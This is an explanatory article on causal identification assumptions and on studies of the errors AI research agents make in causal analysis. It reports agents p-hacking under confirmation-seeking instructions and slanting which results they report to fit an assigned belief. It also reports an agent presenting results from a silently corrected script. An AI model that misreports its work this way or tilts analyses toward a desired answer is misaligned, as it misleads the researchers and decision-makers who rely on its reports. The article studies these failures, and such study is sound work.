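# How AI research assistants should state identification assumptions they cannot verify

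## Why data alone cannot establish a causal effect

AI research assistants are language-model systems that analyse data and write up the results. In medicine and public policy, the questions they analyse are often causal, such as whether a drug lowers mortality or a tax credit raises employment. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in their review *Causal Inference* that answering causal questions requires more assumptions than analysing associations does. These extra assumptions, called identification assumptions, are claims about how the data arose, and the data at hand cannot fully confirm them. An estimate can therefore be calculated correctly from a large, clean dataset and still be wrong because one of these assumptions is false.

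### Potential outcomes and the estimand

Most of the field states causal questions in terms of potential outcomes, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to studies without randomisation. Suppose a patient might be given a drug. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) is the outcome without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

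Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean difference across a whole population, which here is the risk of death if everyone got the drug minus the risk if no one did. Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, illustrate it with an imaginary table showing whether each of 20 members of Zeus's extended family would die with a heart transplant and whether they would die without one. Ten would die if all 20 received a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant changes the fate of 12 of them, killing six and saving six. Real records would show only one of the two outcomes for each person.

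An average effect means little until the estimand is specified. The estimand is the exact quantity to be estimated, defined by the treatment, the alternative it is compared with, the outcome, and the population. Hernán and Robins do not consider "the effect of aspirin" an estimand. The effect of taking 150 mg by mouth daily for five years, compared with taking no aspirin, comes much closer and lacks only an outcome and a population.

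### One table, two worlds

Suppose a hospital asks an assistant whether a drug prevents deaths among patients admitted with a certain illness. The records cover 2,000 patients, and doctors decided who got the drug.

| | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Untreated | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The risk difference is −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.9 to −2.1, and the risk ratio is 0.67. By the usual statistical standard, the difference is far too large to attribute to chance. But the table doesn't establish that the drug caused it, because at least two quite different situations would produce the same table.

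In world A, treatment was as good as random. The two groups were alike in everything that affects survival, so the untreated patients show what would have happened to the treated ones without the drug. Of every 100 treated patients, 15 would have died without it and 10 did. The drug saves 5 patients in 100, so the average treatment effect on mortality is −5 percentage points.

In world B, the drug has no effect: with or without it, 30% of frail patients die and 5% of robust patients die. Doctors tended to withhold the drug from patients who looked too weak to tolerate it, so 20% of treated patients are frail, compared with 40% of untreated patients. The records do not show which patients are frail.

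| World B | Frail patients | Deaths at 30% | Robust patients | Deaths at 5% | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 60 | 800 | 40 | 100 |
| Untreated | 400 | 120 | 600 | 30 | 150 |

The totals match the hospital's table. Across all 2,000 patients, the risk of death is 12.5% with or without the drug, so the average treatment effect is zero.

The data would also fit a harmful drug. If only 10% of the treated patients were frail, 75 of the treated patients would have died without the drug. Since 100 died, the drug would have killed 25. Hernán and Robins similarly note that, without an outside assumption, their own transplant data are compatible with a treatment that helps, harms or has no effect. The treatment's actual effect depends on how the other risk factors divide between the groups.

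### Identification and estimation

Causal inference involves two separate tasks, identification and estimation. Identification means showing that the estimand could be computed from unlimited data of the kind at hand, given stated assumptions. Estimation means calculating it from the finite sample available. The confidence interval is part of estimation and describes how far the observed difference between the two groups might differ from the true difference because of which patients happened to be in the sample.

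*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines identification precisely. Let P describe a possible world in full, including both potential outcomes, and let P_obs be the part that records can contain: measured characteristics, treatment received and actual outcome. An estimand g assigns a number to every P. Within a given set of possible worlds, g is identifiable if any two worlds with the same P_obs also have the same g(P). Worlds A and B have the same P_obs, but the average treatment effect is −5 points in A and 0 in B, so it is not identifiable while both are in the set. An identification assumption removes worlds from the set. Assuming that treatment was as good as random removes world B, and −5 estimates the drug's effect only once B is removed.

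Studying more patients would not solve this problem. If the hospital collected 100,000 patients in each group and found the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between −5.3 and −4.7 points. That would be a more precise estimate in world A, but in world B the interval would exclude the true effect of zero by a wider margin than in the smaller study, where the upper limit was −2.1. *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* (Didelez, 2025) distinguishes statistical bias, which often vanishes as samples grow, from structural bias, which comes from the study design, the database or the plan of analysis.

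The hospital example is typical. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into three layers: what one sees, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened had one acted differently. They prove that for almost all causal models (the exceptions have measure zero), information from a lower layer does not determine the answers at higher layers. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's adage for this is "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim and colleagues add that more data or computing time will not settle those answers if the analysis can express only lower-layer facts.

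Even a very capable AI assistant cannot tell from the data alone which causal explanation is correct. It can draw on pharmacology or on trials of similar drugs, and it may identify frailty as a likely confounder before a human analyst does. But this knowledge comes from outside the data, so it enters the analysis as an assumption, perhaps a very good one, and the assistant still has to tell the reader about it.

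Automation can also make the assumption harder to find. Stith and colleagues describe causal foundation models, which are neural networks trained on simulated datasets with known causal effects. Given a new dataset, these models estimate an effect in a single pass, without the usual steps of choosing which variables to adjust for and checking whether the groups are comparable. The estimate still depends on assumptions, which are built into the choice of worlds to simulate. A network trained only on worlds without hidden confounding would return something near −5 points for the hospital, because its training excluded world B. Stith and colleagues note that where the identification conditions fail, the remaining uncertainty is structural, and only an actual intervention could reduce it.

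### The assumptions, and what data can do about each

Had the hospital recorded frailty, an analyst could have recovered the right answer in world B. Write A for the treatment a patient received (1 or 0), X for the measured characteristics and Y for the actual outcome. The risk of death if everyone received treatment a is then

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σₓ P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x) P(X = x)

= Σₓ P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a, X = x) P(X = x)

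= Σₓ P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x) P(X = x).

The first line only splits the population into kinds of patient. The step to the second line uses unconfoundedness, the step to the third uses consistency, and positivity ensures that every term in the last line is defined. That line contains only quantities from the records. With 30% of all patients frail, it gives 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 5% = 12.5% for the drug and the same for no drug, so the difference is zero, as it should be.

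*Consistency* means that the outcome we observe for a patient is the potential outcome under the treatment that patient received: Y = Y(a) whenever A = a. This assumption can fail, though it looks like a tautology, because "the treatment" in the question may differ from the treatment in the records. Hernán and Robins imagine asking about heart transplants by surgeons who have performed at least ten in the past five years, using a dataset in which every surgeon has performed between five and nine, so no patient in the data received the treatment in question. A good record of surgeons' experience would expose the mismatch, so analysts can partly check consistency when the data distinguish versions of the treatment. They rely on expert agreement about whether the remaining differences matter, and experts revise their judgments. In the hospital example, "got the drug" might cover both a dose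 on arrival and a dose on the third day. Analysts usually also assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is false for vaccines, for example.

*Unconfoundedness* means that among people with the same values of the measured variables, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared: Y(a) ⫫ A | X for each a, where ⫫ means "is independent of". It is also called conditional exchangeability or no unmeasured confounding. It holds in world A but not in world B, where X omits frailty. Taken alone, the assumption cannot be tested with the data. Verifying it would require comparing P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a, X = x) with P(Y(a) = 1 | A ≠ a, X = x), and the second quantity is about how people who did not receive a would have fared under a. Hernán and Robins therefore call the check logically impossible. Measuring more variables makes the assumption more plausible,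 but no list of variables can be shown to be complete. An ideal randomised trial satisfies the assumption by design, which is the main reason for running one.

An analyst can partly get around this problem by committing to a fuller causal model, with claims about which variables do and do not affect each other. Such a model may imply patterns that the data can contradict. Didelez describes these checks as able to falsify assumptions but not verify them, so passing such a falsification test leaves the assumption unproved. A failure refutes the fuller model as a whole, and the fault may lie in some part of it other than unconfoundedness.

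*Positivity*, or overlap, means that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of each treatment: P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every a in the comparison and every x that occurs. If no frail patient ever gets the drug, any estimate of how frail patients fare on it is extrapolation. An analyst can partly check positivity by counting treated and untreated patients within each category of X, and Didelez regards it as the only one of the standard assumptions open to an empirical check. But if a group has no treated patients, the counts don't show whether treatment was impossible for that group or the sample happened to include none who were treated. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, make this distinction between deterministic and stochastic positivity. Summary plots can also mislead. In Didelez's example of hormonal treatment for breast cancer, patients with no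 positive lymph nodes never received the treatment, yet a plot of each patient's estimated probability of treatment showed satisfactory overlap. These checks also cover only recorded variables, so the hospital cannot count frail patients in each group if it never recorded who was frail.

When unconfoundedness is not credible, an analyst can try to estimate the treatment's effect using an instrument, which is something that shifts who gets treated. Suppose some of the hospital's doctors prescribe the drug readily and others sparingly, and patients see whoever is on duty. The doctor's prescribing habit, Z, could serve as an instrument, but only if patients reach the two kinds of doctor as if at random and the habit affects survival only through the drug. The second condition is the *exclusion restriction*. If Y(a, z) is the outcome under treatment a and instrument value z, the restriction requires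 Y(a, z) = Y(a, z′) for every a and any two values z and z′. It fails if the doctors who prescribe readily also monitor their patients more closely.

Data can sometimes refute an instrument. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper that in fact dates from 1995, derived a condition that every valid instrument must meet when the variables are discrete. For a yes-or-no treatment, outcome and instrument it includes

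P(Y = 0, A = a | Z = 0) + P(Y = 1, A = a | Z = 1) ≤ 1,

and the same with the two values of Z exchanged. The reasoning is short. Under the exclusion restriction a patient's outcome on treatment a is the same whichever doctor prescribes it. No type of patient can therefore survive on a under one doctor and die on a under the other, so the two terms describe separate slices of the population and cannot add up to more than the whole. A sum above 1 shows that the instrument affects the outcome directly or that its assignment was not random.

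Pearl said that the test screens out only very bad instruments. In the hospital, it could not screen out any instrument that divided the patients evenly. If each kind of doctor saw 1,000 patients, the two terms for a = 0 together count at most the 1,000 untreated patients, over a denominator of 1,000, so their sum cannot exceed 1. The same holds for the treated patients. If an assistant reported that such an instrument "passed", its reader would learn nothing about whether the instrument was valid.

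Stricter tests require another assumption, usually monotonicity, which here means that any patient who would get the drug from a sparing prescriber would also get it from a ready one. If such a test fails, monotonicity may be false while the exclusion restriction holds. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) proposes a method for distinguishing violations of the two assumptions. For continuous treatments such as a dose, *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (Gunsilius, 2018) proves a conjecture by Pearl that no test is possible in the most general case, even with infinite data. Mild restrictions, such as requiring the outcome to vary continuously with the dose, restore testable implications. Data can therefore refute the exclusion restriction only in some settings and cannot confirm it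 in any.

### What the assistant owes its reader

An assistant that reports only "the drug reduces mortality by 5 points (95% interval 2.1 to 7.9)" has assumed world A without saying so. It should also state the assumptions needed to read that number as an effect, and how the true effect could differ from it if they are false. For the hospital, the most important assumption is that treated and untreated patients would have died at the same rate without the drug. The assistant can add that if frail patients die at six times the rate of robust ones, and made up 20% of the treated but 40% of the untreated, the drug has no effect. A doctor who knows the ward could then check whether the groups differed in this way. Standard tools can make this more systematic. The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result away, and bounds give the range of effects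 compatible with the data under weaker assumptions.

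## Errors of design and calculation in automated causal analysis

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used coding agents, tools such as Claude Code that write and run analysis code on their own. Among economists, 39% regularly used coding agents, compared with 6% of public health researchers. Anthropic makes Claude Code and recruited respondents by offering access to Claude, so the survey probably overstates how common such tools were.

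A few projects do without a human researcher. In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, AI agents write complete papers on the effects of public policies. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 generates the idea, fetches public data, runs the analysis, and drafts and revises the paper, while other models review the work. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes the papers as fully automated, with no human guidance. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then compares the papers in pairs, both with each other and with papers from leading economics journals, and picks the winner of each pair. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the ratings of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones in April 2026. The mean Elo rating was 1263 for the AI papers and 1743 for the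 human ones. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means that a human paper with the mean rating would beat an AI paper with the mean rating in about 94% of comparisons.

The judge is instructed to reward credible identification, but a ranking cannot show whether a particular estimate is right, or why it is wrong. To find out, researchers have given AI systems tasks with a known or agreed answer. An assistant has to read the setting, choose a design, give each variable a role, write the code and report the result. A mistake in these steps can change which assumptions the result depends on, so an assistant may clearly state the assumptions of an analysis it should not have run.

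### Reading the setting

In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on CausalPitfalls, a set of 75 questions with simulated datasets. The best model, o4-mini, earned 43% of the available points when it could write code. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

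Each problem came in five versions, worded to give the model different amounts of help. The easiest version of one problem names the confounder, includes an instruction to adjust for it, and asks about Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the whole population reverses within subgroups. The hardest version asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the problems, o4-mini's score with code fell from 57% on the easiest wordings to 33% on the hardest, and its score without code fell from 61% to 18%. A hospital that asks whether a drug prevents deaths is usually asking the hardest version, because it will rarely tell the assistant to adjust for frailty.

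Du and colleagues also gave three models simulated data on a drink's effect on health and varied only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time, so it was right only when the data showed a benefit. An assistant needs outside knowledge to identify an effect, but GPT-4o and Gemini let the name override the data. If an assistant did the same with a well-known drug, readers could not tell from its stated assumptions why it reached its conclusion.

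### Choosing a design

Causal designs differ mainly in what they use as a stand-in for what would have happened without the treatment. An analyst may adjust for measured characteristics, which relies on unconfoundedness, or use an instrument. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. It relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff that determines who gets treated, such as an income limit for a benefit.

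AI agents left to themselves strongly favour difference-in-differences. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI One-Shot Papers*, counted the designs of 592 APE papers and found that 64.2% reported using difference-in-differences or an event study, a close relative that traces an effect period by period. Another 20% used regression discontinuity. Only about 35% of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers in empirical microeconomics mention difference-in-differences. That figure counts mentions rather than use, but the gap remains when mentions are compared, since nearly 74% of APE papers mention the method at least three times. Part of the gap may come from APE's subject, because the method suits public data on policies that only some places adopted. Goldsmith-Pinkham argues that agents favour the method because it is the easiest design to apply mechanically, although applying it credibly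 takes a lot of judgement. Software can compute the estimate for any two groups and two periods, whether or not their trends would have been parallel without the policy.

Zampa's results also suggest that the agents do best on familiar topics. AI papers received higher ratings when their topics were already well covered in the economics literature, while human papers showed no such pattern. But there were only 41 human papers, and the AI judge may be biased toward familiar topics.

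When a question calls for some other design, models often miss it. *CauSciBench*, a benchmark that Acharya, Zhang and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, tested seven frontier models on more than 300 questions drawn from scientific publications, textbooks, well-known datasets and synthetic scenarios. The models did worse on real datasets than on the others, and *CauSciBench* identifies the choice of method as the main obstacle. Models often fell back on methods that measure correlation, which in the hospital example would mean subtracting 15% from 10% and calling the result the drug's effect.

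One remedy is to guide the agent's choice of method. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that uses a decision tree to choose a method, runs diagnostics on the data and changes the method if they find a problem. This agent had the best average performance on CauSciBench across several families of models, including the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, although particular frontier models can also do well with other prompts. The diagnostics can catch some violated assumptions, but none would reveal that the hospital never recorded frailty.

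Agents that can run their own experiments have similar trouble. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents investigated simulated systems on a limited budget, deciding what to vary and when to stop. Of the errors the researchers could attribute to a cause, 94.4% in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones came from the design of the experiments. The rest came from the inferences agents drew afterwards.

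### Filling in the details

An assistant can name the right design and still get its parts wrong. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 174 questions on 139 real datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, a model receives the data and a description of the variables. It must return an estimate and a full specification of the analysis: the strategy, the estimand, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for, and details such as the instrument or the cutoff. A specification counts as right only if every part agrees with a reference answer. The adjustment variables must include all those needed for identification and none that would bias the result.

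In the benchmark's newest version, GPT-5.3 named the right strategy for 81.0% of questions and got the whole specification right for 37.9%. The figures in an earlier version were 84% and 30%. Results vary a good deal between research designs.

| Design | Whole specification right | Right strategy | Median error of estimate | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 59.7% | 94.0% | 9.7% | 67 |
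| Instrument | 36.4% | 86.4% | 50.1% | 22 |
| Adjustment for measured variables | 30.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% | 40 |
| Regression discontinuity | 11.4% | 95.5% | 21.0% | 44 |
| All, including one randomised trial | 37.9% | 81.0% | 13.5% | 174 |

Strict scoring explains part of the gap. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, the model mislabeled the estimand as a local average treatment effect, which is the effect on people whose treatment an instrument changes. The reference answer was the effect on people at the cutoff. The calculation can be right despite this error. But even if all 28 answers had no other fault and the scorers had accepted them, the overall score would have risen only to 54%. Readers also need the correct label to know which people the estimate describes.

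The most common fault was in the adjustment variables. In 42 of the 108 wrong specifications, the model left out variables that the reference answer required. For a difference-in-differences study of parliamentary gender quotas and public health spending, it adjusted for nothing, while the reference specification adjusts for five characteristics of each country from an earlier period. Without adjustment, the analysis must assume that spending in countries with and without quotas was on parallel trends overall, rather than only among countries with similar characteristics.

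In another 10 cases, the model adjusted for a variable it should not have, such as one that the treatment affects. This mistake cannot be detected from the data alone, as the hospital's figures for world B show. Suppose a column with the same counts as frailty in world B instead marked a complication that developed after treatment, and treatment was as good as random. The drug would then prevent complications and save 5 patients in 100. Adjusting for the complication would give an estimated effect of zero, because it would compare treated and untreated patients with the same complication status and so leave out the benefit of preventing complications. If the column marked frailty on admission, the same adjustment would also give zero, which would be correct. To decide whether to adjust, an assistant has to know what the column means and when the hospital recorded it.

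Sometimes the model missed the source of identification altogether. In one study, researchers estimated how the share of sisters among a man's siblings affects his attitudes to gender roles, using the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument because it is roughly random. GPT-5.3 found the treatment and the outcome but adjusted for measured variables and named no instrument. A report on that analysis would direct readers to check whether families with more daughters differ in other ways. Under the original design, readers need to check the exclusion restriction, which is that the next-younger sibling's sex affects a man's attitudes only through the overall mix of siblings.

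The most worrying mistake for a reader was that GPT-5.3 called a study a randomised trial when the study's description didn't say that treatment was random. A reader who believes that a study was randomised has little reason to ask about unmeasured confounding. The model made this mistake in 24 questions about one textbook study, on home visits by specialists and children's cognitive outcomes, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment". It adjusted for none of the 25 characteristics that the description lists as measured at the start. Because these questions repeat one misreading, they exaggerate how often it would happen elsewhere.

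The model could choose the wrong design and still produce a nearly correct estimate. For questions that called for adjustment, it chose the wrong strategy 60% of the time, yet its median error was only 4.0%. Across all designs, 83.3% of its estimates fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. Someone who checked only the estimates would have missed most of the design errors.

The benchmark has only one reference answer for each question, but in experiments where many analysts received the same data, competent people chose different analyses. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore be defensible alternatives. Sawarni and colleagues also tested only one model, with a simple set-up, and newer models have since appeared.

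### Writing and running the code

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, studied analyses that run smoothly but give the wrong answer, so there is no crash to reveal the error. Their benchmark separately scores whether a model recognises the kind of method, specifies the design, writes code that runs, and recovers the intended estimate. Like *CausalDS* (2026), another recent benchmark, it uses synthetic data, which come with a reference answer that real data usually lack.

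In one part of the benchmark, seven models wrote code for 100 simulated datasets, with one attempt at each. Of the 426 analyses that ran without error, 66 (15.5%) failed. Forty of these gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference, and 26 gave no estimate that the scorer could extract. The 50% margin is generous. If the reference were −5 percentage points, any estimate from −2.5 to −7.5 would pass. With a 10% margin, the failure rate was 27.2%.

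The failure rate differed greatly between models. Kimi produced 35 of the 66 failures from only 45 analyses that ran, while the other six models together failed in 31 of 381, or about 8%. Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring three times after most of the results were in. The changes were reasonable, such as comparing each estimate with what a standard method finds in the same data, but as they were made, the overall failure rate fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models are in the sample and how their work is scored.

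Agreement between models does not guarantee a right answer. In an early trial, nine models all produced working code for a regression discontinuity problem whose reference answer was 1.428. Models from two companies returned the same wrong answer, 5.075, because they had run a standard routine on only part of the data range it needed.

Another part of the benchmark tests planning and execution separately. A model first reads a description of a real study and commits to a design, including the estimand, the role of each variable, the comparison group and the assumptions. The researchers store a digital fingerprint of this design before they reveal anything about the data, so they can detect any later change. Some economists similarly register pre-analysis plans before a trial. In a fresh session, the model receives its design and a description of a synthetic dataset with the same structure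 as the real study, and writes the code. The researchers repeat this second stage with a reference design in place of the model's own. If the result improves, the model's design contributed to the error.

Across 23 studies and nine models, the share of attempts that recovered both the estimate and its standard error rose from 15.0% when the models used their own designs to 51.5% when they used the reference design. The reference design also specified practical details such as units and how to calculate the standard error, so better design does not explain the whole gain. But the share that recovered the estimate, regardless of the standard error, rose almost as much, from 21.1% to 53.6%.

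Claude-based agents had built the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. Without those two models, the figures were 9.3% and 39.4%, so the gain does not depend on them. The evidence from six studies added later is weaker. The researchers had fixed every convention in advance only for the last two of these, and there all of the gain came from the Claude models. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the Claude models were stronger or shared habits with the agents that wrote the references.

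Even with the reference design, 48.5% of attempts failed, and many of these failures seem to have occurred because the code did not run. Where a model's code ran under both designs, recovery rose from 35.9% to 98.5% with the reference design, although these are selected cases. The models had one attempt, few software packages and a limit on the length of their answers, and GPT-4o never produced code that met the rules. An assistant that can test and repair its code should fail less often for this reason, but the repaired code may still implement the wrong design.

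Other evidence suggests that agents do much better once somebody has settled the design. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the results had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within its 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the true effect in nine of ten simulated datasets when it followed a fixed plan with supporting software, but did far worse when given only a prompt. However, the effect on treated people is largely identifiable in those datasets, so this success is weak evidence of how the workflow would handle an unrecorded confounder.

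An AI agent's code does not always carry out a good plan correctly. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reanalysed a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The test had 27 runs across three modes of use, and 18 of the runs involved analysing the data. The evaluators expected the agent to describe associations, so the test is more relevant to execution than to identification.

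The agent wrote its own plan in nine runs and chose the right statistical framework each time. But in two of the modes, the code in all six of these runs dropped the same 184 eyes from one analysis, leaving 5,794 instead of 5,978. This happened because the agent had written a strict inequality where the original analysis included eyes exactly at the boundary. The code did not crash, and the repeated runs agreed with one another.

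The most detailed plan excluded the number of injections from the model, but the agent's code included it. The agent made the same mistake when the researchers supplied a plan that excluded the variable and explained why. In four of those runs, the hazard ratio for better vision at the start, which compares how quickly patients reached good vision, was between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43. The evaluators advise checking the formula in the code, because the agent may not follow a correct plan.

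The agent also didn't check assumptions it could have tested with the data. None of the 18 runs tested whether the hazard ratios stayed constant over time, as the model requires, though one mentioned the requirement. The original human analysis had the same problem, since several important variables violated this assumption. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs, so it evidently could do the checks but needed to be asked.

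### Reporting the result

In the Moorfields test, the agent usually copied its numbers into the text accurately, so errors in the analysis carried over into the text. In one run, a coding error reversed the direction of a result. The agent reported that patients with better vision at the start "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time, and did not treat this as a reason to check the code. Another run concluded that one drug was better at restoring good vision, although the original study had found no such difference. In a third, the first script crashed and the agent reported results from a corrected one without mentioning the change. Of 17 written summaries, the evaluators found 8 fully satisfactory, 7 with minor issues and 2 with errors that mattered clinically.

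Readers can't reliably tell a correct analysis from an incorrect one by its prose. Zhang and colleagues used a simple keyword check to see whether each model's text stated the true direction of the effect. The text did so in 67.8% of correct analyses and 60.0% of incorrect ones.

None of these tests measures how well a written report names its identification assumptions. In CausalVerify, models list their assumptions in a form when they commit to a design, and the researchers compare the list with a reference, but a report's reader may never see that form. CausalPitfalls gives credit for noticing a confounder that is already in the data. At Moorfields, the evaluators looked for cautious language and appropriate caveats, but did not score whether a caveat named the assumption on which the result depended. In CausalReasoningBenchmark, a model can earn full marks by naming the right instrument,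 even if it doesn't tell the reader that the estimate is wrong if the instrument affects the outcome other than through the treatment.

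## How results shift with the model and the instructions

A competent analysis is one of many that the same data could support. Suppose the hospital's assistant must decide whether to count deaths in hospital or deaths within 30 days, whether to exclude patients who died within hours of arriving, and whether to adjust for age in years or in bands. A statistician could defend either option in each case. Three such choices allow eight analyses, and ten allow 1,024. Analytic variation is the spread of answers that defensible choices produce from one dataset. Statisticians call the branching choices a "garden of forking paths". They call it p-hacking when someone tries many analyses in search of a significant result and reports only that one.

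Human analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts a 2018 study in which 29 teams used one dataset to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Studies like this take months or years to organise. With AI agents, researchers can repeat the exercise cheaply and change the model or its instructions while keeping the data and the question fixed.

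A single AI report gives the result of one set of analytical choices. Its confidence interval is calculated with those choices fixed, so it doesn't show how much the answer would have changed if the assistant had made other reasonable choices.

### Variation under identical instructions

Agents can disagree even when nobody steers them toward a particular result. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same instructions and ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, each worked alone on six questions about how the market had changed. "Nonstandard errors" are the uncertainty that comes from differences between analysts, whereas standard errors come from sampling. The questions concern trends rather than causes, so unmeasured confounding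 did not contribute to the disagreements.

The agents' disagreement depended largely on how precisely the instructions defined the quantity. The instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen, by a median of 6.2% a year. The instructions did not define "daily trading volume". Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers can be right, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the period. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points. A reader with only one of the reports would not have known that other agents had measured volume differently.

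The choice of measure also depended on the model. To judge whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one return predicts the next. Every Opus agent used variance ratios, which compare price movements over shorter and longer intervals. A hospital that switched models could therefore get a different analysis without anyone deciding to change the method.

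Automated peer review did not reduce the spread. After two AI reviewers had criticised each report, many agents revised their work, but on the questions with the most room for interpretation their estimates moved away from the middle about as often as towards it. Showing every agent the five highest-rated reports had a much stronger effect. Some of this was clearly imitation. The five reports did not all measure volume the same way, and 91% of the agents changed their measure after seeing them. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were more alike within the dominant groups but no more correct.

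### Instructions that favour an answer

A model may be good at reaching correct conclusions and still change them for bad reasons. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) distinguishes intelligence, the capacity to reach a correct conclusion, from integrity, the stability of conclusions when irrelevant cues change. The result a user hopes to find is an irrelevant cue.

Bertran and colleagues varied this cue in 4,946 runs, using two Claude models, two Qwen models and three datasets: the referee data, American election surveys, and a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers. They gave each agent a hypothesis, a fixed estimand and one of five personas, descriptions of the analyst's attitude written into the instructions. The analyst was neutral in one persona, considered the hypothesis implausible in another and considered it plausible in a third. The other two personas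 told the agent to look for supporting results, and the stronger version openly encouraged p-hacking.

An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and passed 67% of them. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder personas and more than half under the two that sought confirmation. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported still differed between the most sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Auditing narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The personas that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed modestly, so an instruction to search for confirmation mattered far more than an expectation.

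The largest gap occurred in the randomised trial. Randomisation makes unconfoundedness credible by design, but the agents still had to decide how to handle zeros, which covariates to include and how to model differences between programmers. Instructions can therefore shift results considerably even when a study has strong identification.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an agent a belief could be enough to shift its results. They gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions: how immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. They assigned 20 agents to each belief and asked them for rigorous analysis, without requesting any particular result. Each agent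 ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then chose one of the 100 to report.

On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the assigned beliefs. The immigration question had a human benchmark, because 42 research teams with known views on immigration had already analysed the same surveys. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The two groups of agents differed by 0.020, 72% of the human gap. They still differed by 0.008 after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years to break any real relationship with welfare attitudes.

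According to the logs, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap opened as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened when they chose which analysis to report. In one case, two agents saw almost the same negative association in data pooled across countries. The agent with the anti-immigration persona took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with the pro-immigration persona attributed it to confounding between countries and set out to compare each country with itself over time.

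The worry about confounding was reasonable and applied equally to both analyses, but the only agent to raise it was the one whose assigned belief the result contradicted. This is a particular danger for statements of assumptions, because an assistant may question an assumption only when the result is unwelcome, and each report will look sensible by itself.

### Estimates and verdicts

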